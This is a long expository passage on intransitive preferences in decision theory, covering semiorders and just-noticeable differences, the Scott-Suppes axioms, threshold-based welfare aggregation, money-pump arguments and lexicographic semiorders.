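Armstrong mainly criticized the theory of consumer choice that John Hicks and Roy Allen had published in 1934. The theory sorts baskets of goods into sets, which economists draw as indifference curves, and assumes that a consumer is indifferent between any two baskets in the same set. Armstrong asked his readers to imagine replacing the cheese in a meal of bread and cheese with more bread, a little at a time. The consumer may be indifferent between each meal and the one before it, yet find the last meal clearly better or worse than the first. In that case,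 the meals cannot all belong to one indifference set.

Others had made similar observations. Francis Edgeworth wrote of a "just perceivable increment" in 1881, and Pareto compared people to a balance that cannot register very small weights. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen explored intransitive indifference in a 1936 article, which Armstrong later apologised for overlooking. But Armstrong argued the point most forcefully, writing in 1950 that the only explanation that seemed to work was the "imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind".

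Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. According to Weber's law, which dates from the nineteenth century, it is a fixed proportion of the starting amount. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 can just tell 1,000 grams from 1,020.

### Luce's 401 cups of coffee

Armstrong argued mostly by example. The mathematician Duncan Luce made the idea precise in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He began with a thought experiment about someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five.

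The drinker cannot taste a hundredth of a cube, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 2, then between cup 0 and cup 3, and so on up to cup 400. But she prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

Luce modelled her preferences with a utility for each option and a threshold, which he did not apply to physical quantities such as grams of sugar but to utility. If u(x) is the utility of x and δ is a positive number, then

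x is strictly preferred to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

If neither utility exceeds the other by more than δ, she is indifferent. Luce called preferences of this form a semiorder. Unlike in an ordinary ordering, the sizes of the utilities matter, not just their rank.

Suppose cups A, B and C have utilities 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the threshold is 1. A exceeds B by 0.6, as B does C, so she is indifferent between A and B and between B and C. But A exceeds C by 1.2, so she prefers A to C, and her indifference is therefore intransitive.

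Her strict preference is always transitive. If she prefers x to y and y to z, then u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(y) > u(z) + δ. Together these give u(x) > u(z) + 2δ, so she prefers x to z.

A fixed threshold in utility is compatible with Weber's law. Suppose the drinker notices a difference only if one cup has over 15% more sugar than another. Cup 16 is the first she can tell from cup 0, a gap of 16 cups. At the sweet end she needs a gap of 66 cups, because cup 334 is the sweetest she can tell from cup 400. If each cup's utility is minus the logarithm of its sugar, the threshold in utility is the logarithm of 1.15, or about 0.14, at both ends. Luce's theory also covers thresholds that vary with the level of utility.

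### Why one scale cannot produce a cycle

Every strict preference in a semiorder is for an option with higher utility. If A were strictly preferred to B, B to C and C to A, A's utility would have to be higher than itself. The same argument rules out cycles of any length.

Without cycles, every finite menu has a best option. In a semiorder, the best options are the one with the highest utility and any others within the threshold δ of it, because no option exceeds any of these by more than δ. In the example, A and B are both best. Like those of the man with the sugar, the drinker's preferences are not an ordering, but she can still choose a best option.

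Her choices can still differ from those of someone with an ordering. When A is unavailable, B and C are both best, and she may take C. When A is available, B is still best but C is not. This could not happen with an ordering, because if two options tie, then on any menu that contains them, either both are best or neither is.

Luce used such differences to extract an ordering from a semiorder. He ranked x above y in any of three cases:

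- The person prefers x to y.
- The person is indifferent between x and some third option that they prefer to y.
- The person prefers x to some third option that ties with y.

In the example, B ranks above C because B ties with A, which beats C. A ranks above B because A beats C, which ties with B. This gives the order A, B, C, although she had only one strict preference among the three. The method never ranks an option above one with higher utility. If x ties with z, then x is at most δ below z, and if z beats y, then z is more than δ above y, so x is above y. Philosophers later disagreed about whether such indirect comparisons reveal real differences between options that seem the same, especially in debates over Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer.

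Luce chose to keep strict preference transitive. According to Aggio, he knew of experiments with contrary results but thought rationality requires transitivity. He quoted the statistician Leonard Savage, who had written that finding a cycle in his own preferences would affect him the same way as finding a contradiction in his beliefs.

### Which preferences fit a threshold

An observer sees a person's choices and not their utilities. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, found exactly which patterns of strict preference could have come from one scale and a fixed threshold. Their definition of a semiorder simplified Luce's and has three axioms:

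- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If a person prefers w to x and y to z, then they prefer w to z or y to x.
- If a person prefers w to x and x to y, then for any other option z, they prefer w to z or z to y.

Transitivity of strict preference is not on the list because it follows from the first two axioms. Suppose a person prefers w to x and x to y. The second axiom then implies that they prefer w to y or prefer x to itself. The first axiom rules out preferring x to itself, so they prefer w to y.

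The second and third axioms each forbid a pattern of preferences among four options. Suppose a woman prefers a week in the mountains for £500 to the same week for £700, and a week at the beach for £500 to the same week for £700. But she has no preference between either mountain holiday and either beach holiday. The second axiom forbids this pattern of two separate pairs.

No utilities with a threshold could produce it. In each pair, the cheap holiday's utility must be more than δ above the expensive one's. Suppose the expensive mountain holiday has at least as much utility as the expensive beach holiday. Then the cheap mountain holiday's utility is also more than δ above the expensive beach holiday's, so she should prefer the cheap mountain holiday. If the expensive beach holiday has more utility, then likewise she should prefer the cheap beach holiday to the expensive mountain one.

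The third axiom says that if three options are ranked in order of preference, no fourth option can tie with all of them. Suppose the woman prefers the mountain week at £500 to the same week at £700, and that to the same week at £900. She cannot then also have no preference between a £700 week at the beach and each of the three. Each preference requires a difference in value of more than δ, so the values of the cheapest and most expensive mountain weeks must differ by more than 2δ, and no number is within δ of both.

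This woman is undecided for an ordinary reason: mountains and beaches are hard to compare, and small changes in price do not help her decide. The forbidden patterns therefore offer a way to distinguish options that are too similar to rank from options that are too different to compare. A threshold on one scale can explain only indecision between similar options.

Scott and Suppes proved that no further axioms are needed. Suzuki (2010) states their representation theorem in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* as follows. For any finite set of options and any positive number δ, strict preferences satisfy the three axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that x is preferred to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ. The value of δ makes no difference, because multiplying every utility and the threshold by the same positive number leaves all the preferences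 unchanged.

The arguments about holidays prove that a threshold implies the axioms. Proving the converse requires finding suitable utilities. Two options' utilities must differ by more than δ if one is strictly preferred and by at most δ if they are tied, so finding the utilities means solving a finite list of inequalities. Scott later gave a simpler proof based on the conditions under which such a list has a solution.

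The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose a person with perfect discrimination faces options with ordinary utilities 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and another option with utility 1, which she prefers to all the others. Her preferences form an ordering and satisfy the axioms. But to fit a fixed threshold, each option in the series would need a new utility more than δ above the last. The new utilities would then grow without limit, so no number would be high enough for the best option.

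The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more flexible kind of threshold, in which each option has a range of utilities instead of a single number. A person prefers one option to another only if the first option's whole range is above the second's. This version allows the row of three with one apart, because a beach holiday could have a range wide enough to overlap with those of all three mountain holidays. It still forbids the two separate pairs.

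In a looser version, the threshold depends on which two options the person is comparing. She might notice a small difference between two flats in the same building but only a larger one between flats in different cities. Even her strict preference can then be intransitive, but it still cannot form a cycle, because she never prefers an option with lower utility. Conversely, if there are finitely many options, any complete preferences without cycles fit some threshold of this kind.

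| Form of the threshold | Is indifference always transitive? | Is strict preference always transitive? | Are cycles possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| One fixed threshold | No | Yes | No |
| A range of utilities for each option | No | Yes | No |
| A threshold for each pair of options | No | No | No |

### A limit of perception or an absence of preference

The mathematics does not determine what a difference below the threshold means. Perhaps the person would prefer one option if she could detect the difference, or perhaps she has no preference, however well she knows the options.

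Armstrong thought that the threshold was a limit of perception, and the coffee example suggests the same. The economist Paweł Dziewulski also takes this view in *Eliciting the just-noticeable difference*. His method uses what a consumer buys at various prices to infer both the size of the threshold and the consumer's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they could discriminate perfectly.

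If this is right, intransitive indifference gives little reason to reject the ideal of an ordering, because the drinker makes no error of reasoning and only fails to taste small differences. Suzuki accordingly treats semiorders as a case of bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for sensible choice by people with limited thought and perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that being unable to tell similar options apart might keep actual people from having the preferences of an ideally rational agent.

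In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards objected that Armstrong had misunderstood the just-noticeable difference, which is a statistical concept. Psychologists present the same two stimuli many times and usually count a difference as noticeable if the person identifies the larger one in 75% of trials. Someone who cannot reliably tell cup 0 from cup 10 might still pick the less sweet cup 60% of the time. If only a rate above 75% counts as a preference, she is indifferent between these two cups, and her indifference is intransitive. If any rate above 50% counts, the same choices might order all 401 cups.

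So whether indifference is transitive depends partly on how the experimenter defines it. Luce knew this and described his threshold as a "non-statistical analogue" of the psychologists' concept. Many years later he wrote that such algebraic models are probably best seen as describing the central tendency of a random process. But Edwards's objection does not remove the everyday phenomenon, because the drinker would still say that cups 0 and 1 taste the same even if her choices over thousands of trials slightly favoured one of them.

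An undetected difference matters to a person only if she cares about more than what she can detect. Suppose the drinker is diabetic and wants as little sugar as possible. If somebody labels the cups, she will take cup 0 over cup 1, so the threshold had concealed a preference. If instead she cares only about taste, the label gives her no reason to choose between two cups that taste the same, so it is misleading to say that she truly prefers the one with less sugar.

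Indifference can also be intransitive when the options are easy to tell apart. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives a first-person example in which the writer is indifferent between cherries and apples, and between apples and peaches, but strongly prefers peaches to cherries. Nobody mistakes an apple for a peach, so an inability to tell the fruits apart cannot explain these preferences. They fit the numbers in the earlier example, with peaches at 1.2, apples at 0.6 and cherries at 0.

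However, a single scale limits how strong the preference for peaches can be. Apples are within one threshold of both other fruits, so peaches can be at most two thresholds above cherries. If that counts as a strong preference, the threshold must be large, and the person must be ignoring substantial differences. It may be more natural to say she finds apples hard to compare with the other two. One could test this by offering her apples in three noticeably different qualities. If all three tied with cherries, no threshold on a single scale could explain her answers.

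If the threshold represents a real absence of preference, better information will not remove it. The person is then a counterexample to the view that rationality requires full transitivity, since she knows everything relevant and can always choose a best option. But it is easy to mistake inattention for an absence of preference. A woman buying a house may ignore a £1 difference between two prices of about £300,000, yet she would accept if the seller offered her the same house for £1 less. She therefore prefers to pay less, and just didn't think the difference was worth considering. A real absence of preference is more plausible for the taste of coffee than for money.

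The Indian economist Tapas Majumdar suggested in 1957 that Armstrong and his opponents used "indifferent" in different senses. For Hicks and Allen, a consumer is indifferent when extra bread exactly compensates her for the cheese she loses. Indifference in this sense is transitive, because if meal A exactly compensates for the loss of B, and B for the loss of C, then A exactly compensates for the loss of C. For Armstrong, she is indifferent when two meals are too similar for her to tell which is better. Majumdar concluded that the two theories are compatible.

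Armstrong objected that every exactly compensating meal would have neighbours that the consumer could not tell from it, so nobody could determine which meals belonged to the indifference set. This objection is strong if economists want to find these sets by observing choices. It is weaker against Majumdar's claim that the sets exist, because one meal might be better for the consumer than another even if she cannot tell them apart.

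### Counting noticeable steps

Economists have since applied semiorders to markets and public policy. In *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, Jamison and Lau (1973) examined individual choice without the usual theory's assumption that consumers have virtually perfect powers of discrimination.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, use the threshold as a unit of measurement, which lets utility compare the sizes of differences as well as rank options. Suppose x is between four and five thresholds above y, and y is between one and two thresholds above z. Every utility function that fits a person's choices with the same threshold must agree on these bounds, so the choices show that the gap between x and y is larger than the gap between y and z.

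Armstrong had also thought that utility was measurable in this way. Georgescu-Roegen objected that this does not follow from intransitive indifference, and Armstrong replied that he had never claimed to deduce it from that alone. How much a threshold can measure depends on which options are available. With only A, B and C, utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0 fit the drinker's choices as well as 1.2, 0.6 and 0 do, so the size of the gap between A and B means little. With a continuous range of options, an economist can measure utility by counting steps the size of the threshold, although choices still do not determine how utility rises within a step.

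Argenziano and Gilboa use these steps to compare gains and losses between people, an idea that goes back to Edgeworth. Arrow had thought such comparisons meaningless. A loss of $100 probably covers more noticeable steps for a poor person than for a rich one. A disabled driver may notice every hundred metres between the car and the door, while another driver might not. These comparisons concern only differences, so they do not require judging whether one person is happier overall than another.

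To derive a rule for society from individual preferences, Argenziano and Gilboa add an axiom called Consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods, society must prefer it exactly when that person does. They also assume that society's preferences are a semiorder. They prove that society must add up everybody's utilities after dividing each person's utility by that person's threshold. One noticeable step therefore counts the same for everyone. If a policy raises one person by three steps and lowers another by one, the net gain is two steps, so society prefers the policy.

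The moral premise that noticeable steps matter equally is open to question. A wine expert who detects small differences between bottles would gain more steps from a better bottle than a guest who detects only large ones, but this hardly gives the expert a stronger claim to the bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that their method can seem counterintuitive.

They also explain why Consistency applies only to changes that leave everyone else's goods exactly as they were. Suppose that society had to prefer any change that one person noticed and liked, provided nobody else noticed it. In a population of a million, everyone else could give one cent to the first person, who would gain almost $10,000. Society would have to prefer this, and also the next round, in which everyone else gives a cent to the second person, and so on through the whole population. After a million rounds, each person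 would have given and received 999,999 cents. Society would have strictly preferred every step and returned to where it began.

Adding utilities avoids this cycle because the sum includes losses that nobody notices. Suppose each person notices a loss only when it exceeds $10, and a cent counts as a thousandth of that step. The givers then lose about 1,000 steps together in each round. The recipient would gain as many only if he kept noticing every extra $10 as he grew richer. That is unlikely, so society would not prefer the transfer. The rejected rule produced a cycle because it applied a threshold to each person separately before combining the results. One person can produce a similar cycle by applying a threshold to each of several characteristics of the options.

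## 1955 onwards: the charge that cyclic preferences can be exploited

A person who applies majority rule to characteristics can have cyclic preferences, but that alone does not make them a mistake. Someone less disturbed by cycles than Savage was needs another reason to give them up, and the usual reasons are practical. Bar-Hillel and Margalit list three: a person with cyclic preferences may have no best option, whoever arranges her comparisons can decide what she ends up with, and a trader can take her money.

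### No best option, and a result that depends on the order

The philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines looking for a flat and finding three she can afford. Edward gives the details in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*.

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden flat | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| Lake flat | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
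| Wall flat | 100 m² | The brick wall next door | 30 minutes |

She prefers the lake flat to the garden flat because it is larger and has a better view. She prefers the wall flat to the lake flat because it is even larger and closer to work. But she prefers the garden flat to the wall flat because of its view and very short commute. So whichever flat she rents, she would rather have one of the others.

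Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, defends a diner, Fred, who is in the same position. Fred prefers spaghetti for $4 to pizza for $2, and saltimbocca for $6 to the spaghetti, but he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Baumann argues that Fred cannot do better than he does, so it is not true that he ought to. This is a good defence of whatever Fred orders, but a weaker one of the preferences that left him without a best meal, since he might have been able to change those.

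A person with cyclic preferences can sometimes still make a reasonable choice from the whole menu. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz treats a preference as a judgement about which of two options to choose when only those two are available, which may not settle what to choose from three. He calls a cycle benign if the person can still choose reasonably from all the options in it, and vicious if she cannot. One rule for choosing excludes an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. This rule allows Thoma any of her three flats. For example, the lake flat beats the garden flat, but the garden flat is not excluded because it beats the wall flat and the lake flat does not. The rule would exclude a second garden flat that was identical but more expensive.

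If she compares the flats two at a time and never rules one out, she can go on switching for ever. If she instead drops the loser of each comparison, the flat she sees last always wins, like the last candidate in a series of votes on Condorcet's example. A letting agent who wants to fill the wall flat can show her the other two first. She picks the lake flat and then gives it up for the wall flat. If her preferences formed an ordering with no ties, she would end up with the same flat whichever flats the agent showed her first.

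### The professor and the dean

The best-known argument against cycles comes from a 1955 article by the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey, who credited the example to Norman Dalkey. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells it with a dean who has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

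The professor already has contract A. The dean offers him C instead for a $20 bribe, then B for another $20, and then A for another $20. The professor prefers each new contract to the one he holds, so he pays each time.

| Trades made | Contract held | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | $0 |
| One | C | $20 |
| Two | B | $40 |
| Three | A | $60 |

He is back where he started, but with $60 less, and the dean can begin again. The psychologist Ward Edwards and two colleagues named this kind of scheme a "money pump" in 1965. Gustafsson thinks it is unclear whether the 1955 article was meant to make quite this point. It may have been meant to show only that the professor would regret any choice among the three contracts.

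The trader doesn't need to own everything in the cycle. In Edward's version, a stamp collector owns stamps A and B, and a dealer owns C. The dealer sells C for A and some money, then A for B and some money, then B for C and some money. Each then has the same stamps as before, but the dealer has some of the collector's money.

### Free swaps between options that tie

Intransitive indifference allows a weaker version of the pump. The man who likes his coffee less sweet might start with a cup containing one spoonful of sugar. A waiter could swap it for a cup with one and a half spoonfuls, and then swap that for a cup with two. Both swaps are free, and the man might not object to either because he can't taste the difference. But the last cup would be noticeably too sweet, and he might pay 20 cents to get the first one back. A series of free swaps as long as the one in Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer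 could lead to something much worse.

But the waiter can't rely on this. When the man is indifferent between two cups, he may swap but has no reason to, so he can protect himself by keeping the one he has. The professor has no such easy defence, because refusing a trade leaves him with a contract he likes less than the one offered.

The waiter could offer a cent for each swap. If the man cares only about taste and money, he will take the cent whenever two cups taste the same. He prefers one and a half spoonfuls plus a cent to one spoonful, and two spoonfuls plus two cents to one and a half plus a cent, but he would still pay 20 cents to go back to one spoonful. This is a cycle of strict preference, and the waiter gains 18 cents a round.

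Gustafsson uses small changes of this kind to extend the argument from cycles to transitivity in general. He assumes that any small cost or bonus will break a tie, which is plausible for two cups that taste the same but not for options that are hard to compare. Someone may be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain so if the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson admits that the assumption takes for granted part of what he wants to prove.

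He therefore gives a second argument that doesn't rely on bonuses. In the coffee example, suppose a die roll decides which cup the man gets, and he can choose among three tickets.

| Roll | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | One spoonful | Two | One and a half |
| 3 or 4 | Two | One and a half | One |
| 5 or 6 | One and a half | One | Two |

Ticket 1 gives him a better cup than ticket 2 on a roll of 1 or 2, and the cups tie on every other roll. Gustafsson assumes that a rational person prefers a gamble that is at least as good on every roll and better on some, so the man must prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. By the same reasoning, he must prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3 and ticket 3 to ticket 1, which is a cycle.

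But the man can reasonably reply that all three tickets give him the same chance of each cup, so he may well be indifferent between them. Ticket 1 is better for him by a whole spoonful on two of the six faces and worse by half a spoonful on the other four. Under Gustafsson's principle, the gain counts and the losses do not, because each loss is too small to taste. It is not obvious that someone with a threshold should accept this principle.

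### What the pump takes for granted

The dean's scheme works only if the professor pays for each swap, keeps the same preferences throughout and considers each offer by itself.

A man who preferred A to B but would not give up a cent to get A would lose nothing. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option does so by some margin, and so will give up something small to get it. What they give up need not be money, as long as they care about it. If even the smallest coin is too much, the dean can ask for a small chance of receiving the coin. The dean will then make money more slowly, but still at no risk.

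This seems right for strict preferences, but some apparent cycles may not consist of them. If some of May's students were only breaking ties, for example, they would have had no reason to pay for any of the swaps.

The payments can also change what a person wants. After the dean has taken $1,000, the professor may no longer be willing to give up $500 of salary for a better title, in which case his preferences are no longer cyclic. Rabinowicz therefore assumes only that the preferences last for as many payments as the scheme requires. One round requires only three, so it is easier to show that the person faces a sure loss than that he will be ruined.

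A person whose preferences change over time can also lose money through a series of trades, so the loss alone does not reveal a cycle. A woman who prefers tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon might pay to swap coffee for tea at nine and tea for coffee at three. She ends the day with coffee again and less money, although her preferences were never cyclic. The loss counts against cyclic preferences only if the person holds all of them at the same time.

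The options must also stay the same from one comparison to the next. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Staying at home as a coward is a different option from simply staying at home, so these preferences form an ordering rather than a cycle. From best to worst, the options are: home, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward.

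However, people could explain away any cycle if they could redescribe options without limit. The professor could say that a full professorship he has paid for is a different job from one he has not paid for. Gustafsson proposes to treat two outcomes as different only when a rational person could care about the difference between them. This is sensible, but it makes the argument against cycles depend on a view about what people may reasonably care about.

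### Seeing the offers coming

The professor would surely recognise the trick by the second round, but remembering the first gives him no reason to refuse if he still considers each offer on its own. When the dean offers him A in exchange for B, he cannot recover the money he has already paid, and refusing would leave him with the contract he likes less.

The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who looks ahead and sees "which way the wind is blowing" may reject an offer and so stop the money pump. Defenders of the argument accept that the professor must know the dean's whole plan for the argument to work, because a trader who knows more than his customer can exploit anyone, however rational.

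Suppose the dean announces his three offers in advance and will stop as soon as the professor refuses one. The professor can then use backward induction, deciding what he would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there.

- At the third offer he would have B and have paid $40. He would accept and end up with A, having paid $60.
- At the second offer he would have C and have paid $20. Accepting would lead to A at a total cost of $60, while refusing would leave him with C for $20. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
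- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C for $20, and refusing leaves him with A. He accepts.

He makes one trade and keeps C, which he prefers to A even at that price. The money pump therefore fails, although his preferences are still cyclic.

In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that works against a person who reasons this way. The dean again makes three offers, but if the professor refuses one, the dean repeats it at the next stage. The professor can therefore accept none, one, two or three offers, with the results shown in order in the four rows of the table above. He prefers each row to the one before it. At the last stage he will accept whatever is on offer, since this moves him down a row. At the second stage he knows that he will accept the last offer in any case, so accepting now also takes him one row further. The same is true at the first stage, so he accepts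 all three offers and ends with A and $60 less, although he could have kept A without paying by refusing every time. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) describes another problem in which backward induction leads a person with cyclic preferences to defeat himself.

A weakness of the persistent dean's scheme is that the professor must predict what he would do after refusing the first offer to see that he should accept it. Refusing would be irrational, and he might doubt that he would choose well at the next stage after making an irrational choice. If he expects to make further mistakes, he may reach a different conclusion about the first offer.

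### A pump with one payment

In 2020, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a pump without this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Its main advantage is that backward induction recommends only choices that end the series. Gustafsson's book presents a pump of this kind, the Upfront Money Pump. The professor has contract A, and the dean says he will make up to three offers in the following order, stopping as soon as the professor accepts one.

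1. The professor can pay $20 and keep A.
2. He can exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. He can exchange A for C, free of charge.

If he refuses all three, he keeps A and pays nothing.

At the third offer he would take C, because he prefers C to A. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between B now and C later, and he would take B. At the first offer he is choosing between keeping A for $20 and getting B later. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays to keep what he already had, although he knew from the start that he could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

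We can show that paying is his only rational choice by assuming only that he chooses rationally, and expects to, as long as he has not yet made a mistake. Suppose he could reach the third offer without making a mistake. He would take C there, and he would have known this when he refused the second offer. He would then have knowingly given up B for C, which is a mistake, so he cannot reach the third offer without making one. Now suppose he could reach the second offer without making a mistake. His only rational choice there would be to take B. So when he refused the first offer, he gave up the chance to have A for $20 and got B instead, which was also a mistake. He should therefore accept the first offer.

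The dean can raise the price by adding offers at the beginning. Suppose that, before the three offers above, he offers to let the professor keep A for $40, then take B for $20, then take C for $20. If the professor refuses all of these, he will end up keeping A for $20. He prefers C for $20 to that outcome, B for $20 to C for $20, and A for $40 to B for $20, so he accepts the first offer and pays $40. Every three extra offers add another $20, and if his preferences never changed as he grew poorer, the first payment could exceed $1,000,000.

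### Three trades, or one at a time

The economist Paul Anand objected in 1993 that someone willing to make each trade singly may not be willing to make them all. The professor prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, but he would refuse if the dean offered him all three trades as a package, which would leave him with A again and $60 poorer. Schick similarly argued that a person can think each of several bets worth taking but refuse the whole set because she can see that together they guarantee a loss.

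This is a strong objection to the original pump, in which the dean gets the professor to accept a bad package by offering it in parts. It is much weaker against the Upfront Money Pump, in which the professor pays once, knowing the whole plan, because of what he predicts he would do if he did not pay.

Peter Fishburn, a mathematician who developed theories of choice without transitivity, objected in 1991 that the money pump applies transitive thinking to intransitive preferences. Someone with transitive preferences can assume that a series of improvements leads to something better than the starting point. The professor has no reason to assume this, since his preferences are a counterexample. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, examine philosophical and economic arguments against cyclic choice and also conclude that such choices can be justified.

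Fishburn's objection doesn't answer the final complaint against the professor, that he would rather have A for nothing than A for $20, because this rests on a single comparison that the professor makes himself. The objection is more promising as a criticism of backward induction. When the dean makes his first offer, four results are still possible: A for $20, B, C, and A for nothing. Backward induction narrows these to A for $20 and B, and the choice then depends on which of the two the professor prefers. This is harmless for someone whose preferences form an ordering, because the option that survives is always the best of the four. Someone with a benign cycle might choose differently from four options than from two, and might think the narrowing loses something that matters.

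He could act on this thought by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, and then doing so. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and defended it in a 1990 book. A resolute professor keeps A and pays nothing. But if his cycle is vicious, he cannot reasonably choose any result as the aim of his plan.

Gustafsson asks why the professor would stick to the plan at the third offer, when he can have C for nothing and prefers it to A. The plan was meant to avoid paying $20, and he no longer risks that. If he refuses C while still preferring it, he acts against his own preference. If the plan has changed his preference, he has escaped the pump only by giving up his cycle, which the argument was meant to show he should do. He might instead care about keeping to his plans for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, but accepts that a purely formal theory of choice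 would not rule it out. Many people do value keeping their resolutions, so a defender of cycles will probably find this premise the easiest to reject.

### Does losing money prove a person irrational?

Rabinowicz designed a money pump that works even against people with foresight, but he does not think it proves that cyclic preferences are irrational. He regards resoluteness as a useful ability that people have to different degrees, not a requirement of rationality. A person who lacks it may make the best decision available at each step and still lose money overall.

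He compares such a person to a married couple with shared assets. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. A trader can give the wife C in exchange for A, then the husband B for C, then the wife A for B, taking a payment each time. The couple lose money even if both know the whole plan, but neither has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational choice. Rabinowicz suggests that one person at different times may be like the two spouses.

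His other comparison is with a woman who thinks there is a one in five chance that somebody will brainwash her tomorrow. If that happens, she will give a particular claim a 50% chance of being true, although she now puts its chance in that case at 75%. A bookmaker sells her two bets today that are fair by her own estimates. One costs $1 and pays $5 if she is brainwashed. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if she is not brainwashed. If she is brainwashed, the bookmaker buys the second bet back for $10, which she will by then consider a fair price. If she is not brainwashed, she loses $1 on the first bet and gets her money back on the second. If she is, she gains $4 on the first and loses $5 on the second. She loses $1 either way, even though she is right to distrust the opinion she may have tomorrow.

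Foresight alone does not save the woman from a loss if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today, and if he adds a few cents to make each bet slightly better than fair. So a person can be open to a sure loss without being irrational. But Rabinowicz himself notes that the woman loses because of a change in her opinions that she has good reason to fear. The professor expects to have the same preferences at every offer, so he can't blame his loss on a later self who thinks differently. The couple's case is also different, because they disagree with each other, while the professor holds all three of his preferences at once.

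Another worry is that similar schemes might trap people with ordinary preferences. Suppose the dean offers an endless series of raises, but anyone who accepts them all must return the money and pay a fee. Everyone prefers more money to less, so it may seem rational to accept every raise and end up paying. Gustafsson replies that a person who expected to accept them all would refuse the first, because accepting it would lead to the fee. Backward induction therefore cannot require her to accept every raise, whereas in the Upfront Money Pump it does require the professor to pay.

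If all of Gustafsson's premises are true, strict cycles of any length are irrational. For the earlier cycle of twelve options, the dean would need twelve offers, one to keep the first option for a small payment and eleven to exchange it for each of the others in turn. Such a dean is unlikely to turn up, but Gustafsson assumes that whether a person's preferences are rational cannot depend on luck, so they are irrational if there is even one possible situation in which they force her to pay for what she already has. But somebody must be able to offer the options in this sequence, which is not true of every cycle, as later examples of a bettor and an investor show.

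The conclusion applies to the man with the sugar only if he also accepts one of the further premises about ties. It also leaves open which of his preferences the professor should give up. Reversing any one of the three would give him an ordering, either ABC, BCA or CAB. The dean could not exploit him under any of these, so he still has to decide how much salary a better title is worth.

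## 1969–1987: thresholds applied to several characteristics

The professor who kept paying the dean was in effect following a rule. He took the higher rank when two salaries differed by $500, but the higher salary when they differed by $1,000. Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Someone using it starts by comparing two options on the characteristic that matters most to her. If the difference exceeds a threshold, she chooses the option that is better on that characteristic. Otherwise she compares them on the next most important characteristic. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionaries, where the second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters are the same.

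A lexicographic rule without a threshold gives an ordering, as it did for the tenant who always takes the cheapest flat. Adding a threshold can produce a cycle, even if the options have only two characteristics.

### Three job candidates

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) illustrated the rule with an employer who thinks intelligence matters far more than experience. She knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, so she treats candidates whose scores differ by up to three points as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit added three candidates to the example.

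| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 115 | 7 |
| B | 117 | 3 |
| C | 120 | 0 |

A and B differ by two points, which she counts as a tie, so she prefers A for his experience. B and C differ by three points, which is also a tie, so she prefers B. But A and C differ by five points, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences form a cycle.

Whether the employer's preferences form a cycle depends on how the rule treats a difference equal to the threshold. Bar-Hillel and Margalit count only differences of less than three points as ties, so the employer prefers C to B and ranks the candidates C, A, B, with no cycle. In his formal statement of the rule, Tversky also counts a difference equal to the threshold as a tie.

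If the employer looked only at IQ, she would be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but would prefer C to A. This pattern, the same as in Luce's coffee example, contains no cycle. A cycle appears when she breaks both ties by experience, because each time she then strictly prefers the candidate with the lower score. She ignores a loss of two points when she prefers A to B and a loss of three when she prefers B to C, but not the five points between A and C. Majority rule counts every loss, however small, so it needs three characteristics to produce a cycle.

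The cycle depends on some of the differences between candidates being small and others large. If all their scores were within three points of each other, experience would settle every comparison. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) points out that in some real decisions the options never differ by a negligible amount, so the threshold has no effect.

The employer could get an ordering by dividing the scores into bands, such as 112 to 115 and 116 to 119, and treating only candidates in the same band as equally intelligent. However, she would then distinguish 115 from 116 but not 112 from 115, which makes little sense if her reason for a threshold is that the scores are unreliable.

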